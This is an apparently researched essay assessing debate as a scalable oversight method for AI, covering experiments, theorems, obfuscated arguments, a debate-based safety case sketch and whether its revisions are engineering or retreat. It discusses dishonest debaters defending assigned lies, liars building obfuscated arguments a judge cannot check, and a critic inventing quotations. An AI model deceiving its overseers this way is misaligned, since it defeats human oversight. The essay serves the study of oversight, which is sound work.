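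Irving attributes the flat results to the debaters. He told 80,000 Hours that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points. He concludes that researchers are not yet testing debate in the conditions it is meant for. He offered this explanation after the results were known, but it leads to the prediction that the number of useful rounds should grow as models improve. Elasky and colleagues used far stronger models in 2026 than those of 2024, and one criticism was still enough. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because their tasks may have needed only one.

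The last row of the table is the most encouraging for the theory. A reply helped only the judge that the researchers had stopped from reasoning privately, as one would expect if rounds of debate help with reasoning that the judge can't do alone. But this is a single comparison, and the critic in those debates was inventing quotations.

### Testing one kind of debate and proving theorems about another

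In most of the experiments, two debaters made speeches for answers the researchers had assigned them, and the judge considered everything and picked an answer. In the theorems, the debaters choose their own answers, each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, and the judge decides only the last claim. Sam Bowman, who worked on the New York University experiments, acknowledged the difference in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He described that work as a "fork" of the older ideas and warned that other people might mean something else by debate.

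Nobody used the halving protocol in the free-form debates, so the protocol hasn't failed when those debates do no better than a single adviser. Success in free-form debate also isn't evidence that people can apply the protocols in the proofs.

Irving and colleagues assigned sides in experiments because people may otherwise tell the truth out of habit. They argued that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would become honest. This argument requires the honest player to beat every possible lie, and in the digit game they tried all nine on every image. Later experiments usually gave the dishonest debater one wrong answer to defend, so an honest win shows only that this particular lie failed. If an honest debater beat each of nine lies 90% of the time, and the results were independent, it would beat all nine only 39% of the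 time. A debater answering an open question has far more than nine lies to choose from.

The experiment closest to the theorems is probably the one that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, in which debaters followed one disputed claim at a time. They also discovered obfuscated arguments in this work. Barnes and Christiano never published accuracy figures, so there are only informal reports about the game that the theory describes, while the field's careful measurements come from a different game. The training experiments of 2026 came closer to the theory by letting the proposer choose its answer, but the judge still had to assess the whole exchange.

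Irving has drawn a similar conclusion about the evidence on obfuscation. In a June 2025 comment on the post he wrote with Brown-Cohen, he said that scalable oversight experiments since the original work, including those on debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". A small experiment could miss the problem by chance. If liars could construct an obfuscated argument for 2% of questions, 100 debates would have a 13% chance of containing none. Short stories, brief exchanges and debaters with little training would also keep such arguments from appearing, however many debates the researchers ran.

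Irving's comment weakens the case for debate at least as much as the case against it. The 2023 experiment found no significant trouble with obfuscated arguments, but if Irving is right, that finding should not reassure debate's supporters.

### Revision as engineering

Someone could see this history as good engineering rather than an effort to protect a theory from refutation. The 2018 paper was explicitly a proposal. It described the complexity results as analogies and listed about a dozen ways the idea could fail, often with a way to measure the failure. Researchers then looked for failures, found a serious one, and published it themselves. The theorists worked out which assumption had caused it and designed protocols without that assumption. When other theorists found a mistake in one of the proofs, they repaired it together.

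Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet experiment on superintelligent systems, so researchers have to anticipate them in other ways. They can design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to matter later, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. In his view, the most useful result would show that one training method overcomes a certain obstacle and another doesn't. By that measure, the theoretical work since 2020 has been productive. It has shown that the original recursive debates can fail against an opponent of equal ability, and under what conditions the newer ones don't.

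In May 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists what still has to be true under the engineering view. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators have long asked for them in industries such as nuclear power. According to the paper's summary, debate would solve outer alignment if developers also had exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Outer alignment means that training rewards the behaviour the developers want. An exploration guarantee is some assurance that models try the strategies that matter during training, so that they don't settle on a bad one because they never found anything better.

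Two of these three conditions date from 2018, when Irving and colleagues worried that self-play might not converge and that judges might be biased. The third, which concerns obfuscated arguments, was added later. Stating the conditions explicitly gives critics something definite to attack, which people trying to protect an idea usually avoid.

### Revision as retreat

The case for calling it a retreat is that the original claim was broad, and each later version was narrowed just enough to exclude the latest counterexample. The introduction to the 2018 paper compares its theorem to having aligned systems "exponentially smarter than the judge". By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that debate might work only for arguments that are small compared with the computing power used in training. In 2023 the guarantee covered procedures that people could in principle carry out from beginning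 to end. The protocols of 2025 and 2026 don't require anyone to write everything out, but they reliably reward honesty only when the argument is stable.

The standard for success in experiments also fell. The 2019 target was more than 90% accuracy, but the later standard was a significant lead over consultancy, which is much easier to show.

Michael called another argument for debate a "motte and bailey", meaning that its supporters can make a large claim and retreat to a smaller one when challenged. Some people argue that debate would solve the whole alignment problem because it makes AI truthful, and a truthful AI could tell us the right thing to do. Michael thinks one can defend only the narrower claim that oversight might lead a model to the conclusions that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. It wouldn't follow that the model does what its user wants, because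 people often ask for something other than what they want, and a judge who sees only the request can't tell.

On this view, the safety case sketch has a large gap, because it needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and there isn't one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* came out about a month after the sketch and solved part of the problem, but Irving still told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution".

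The people who narrowed the claims about debate mostly said that they were doing so, and several of the most damaging assessments come from its inventors.

### Does Lakatos's test fit a design?

Lakatos was writing about theories that describe the world, such as Newton's laws, which are either true or false of the planets. Astronomers who change their assumptions to save those laws may be avoiding the truth. A training method isn't true or false, so if the fourth version works, the failures of earlier versions shouldn't count against it.

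People who propose a method also make claims about it that can be true or false, such as "an honest debater will usually win" or "stable arguments exist for most of the questions we care about". Lakatos's question about novel facts suits such claims quite well. Here the question is whether a revised protocol leads researchers to expect something they wouldn't otherwise have expected, and whether they then find it. For the theorems, it makes more sense to use his standard for mathematics, which is whether the new problem is at least as interesting as the old one. Opinions will differ on that, because checking a stable argument is a smaller task than settling everything in PSPACE, but no real system was going to do the larger task.

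The hard core is more difficult to identify. No single experiment could refute the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Irving and colleagues allowed for settings where it fails, and by 2023 theorists had turned it into a requirement that protocols had to meet. The only constant has been the belief that a weak judge can learn something from an opponent with a reason to object, which hardly anyone would deny.

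Some of the researchers don't defend even this at all costs. Resolution pursues scalable oversight alongside five other lines of research, including learning theory and the study of models' personalities. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they don't expect to need all six to succeed, so they can drop one if it fails.

How much it would matter if this one failed depends partly on how hard the whole problem is. Irving debated that question in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference. In the transcript (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky begins by saying that aligning superintelligent systems is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled by hand that he disagreed strongly.

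But he isn't confident in the existing methods. He told 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether researchers can still find methods that do, and we can't learn much about that from the experiments on debate so far, because their exchanges were short and their questions shallow.
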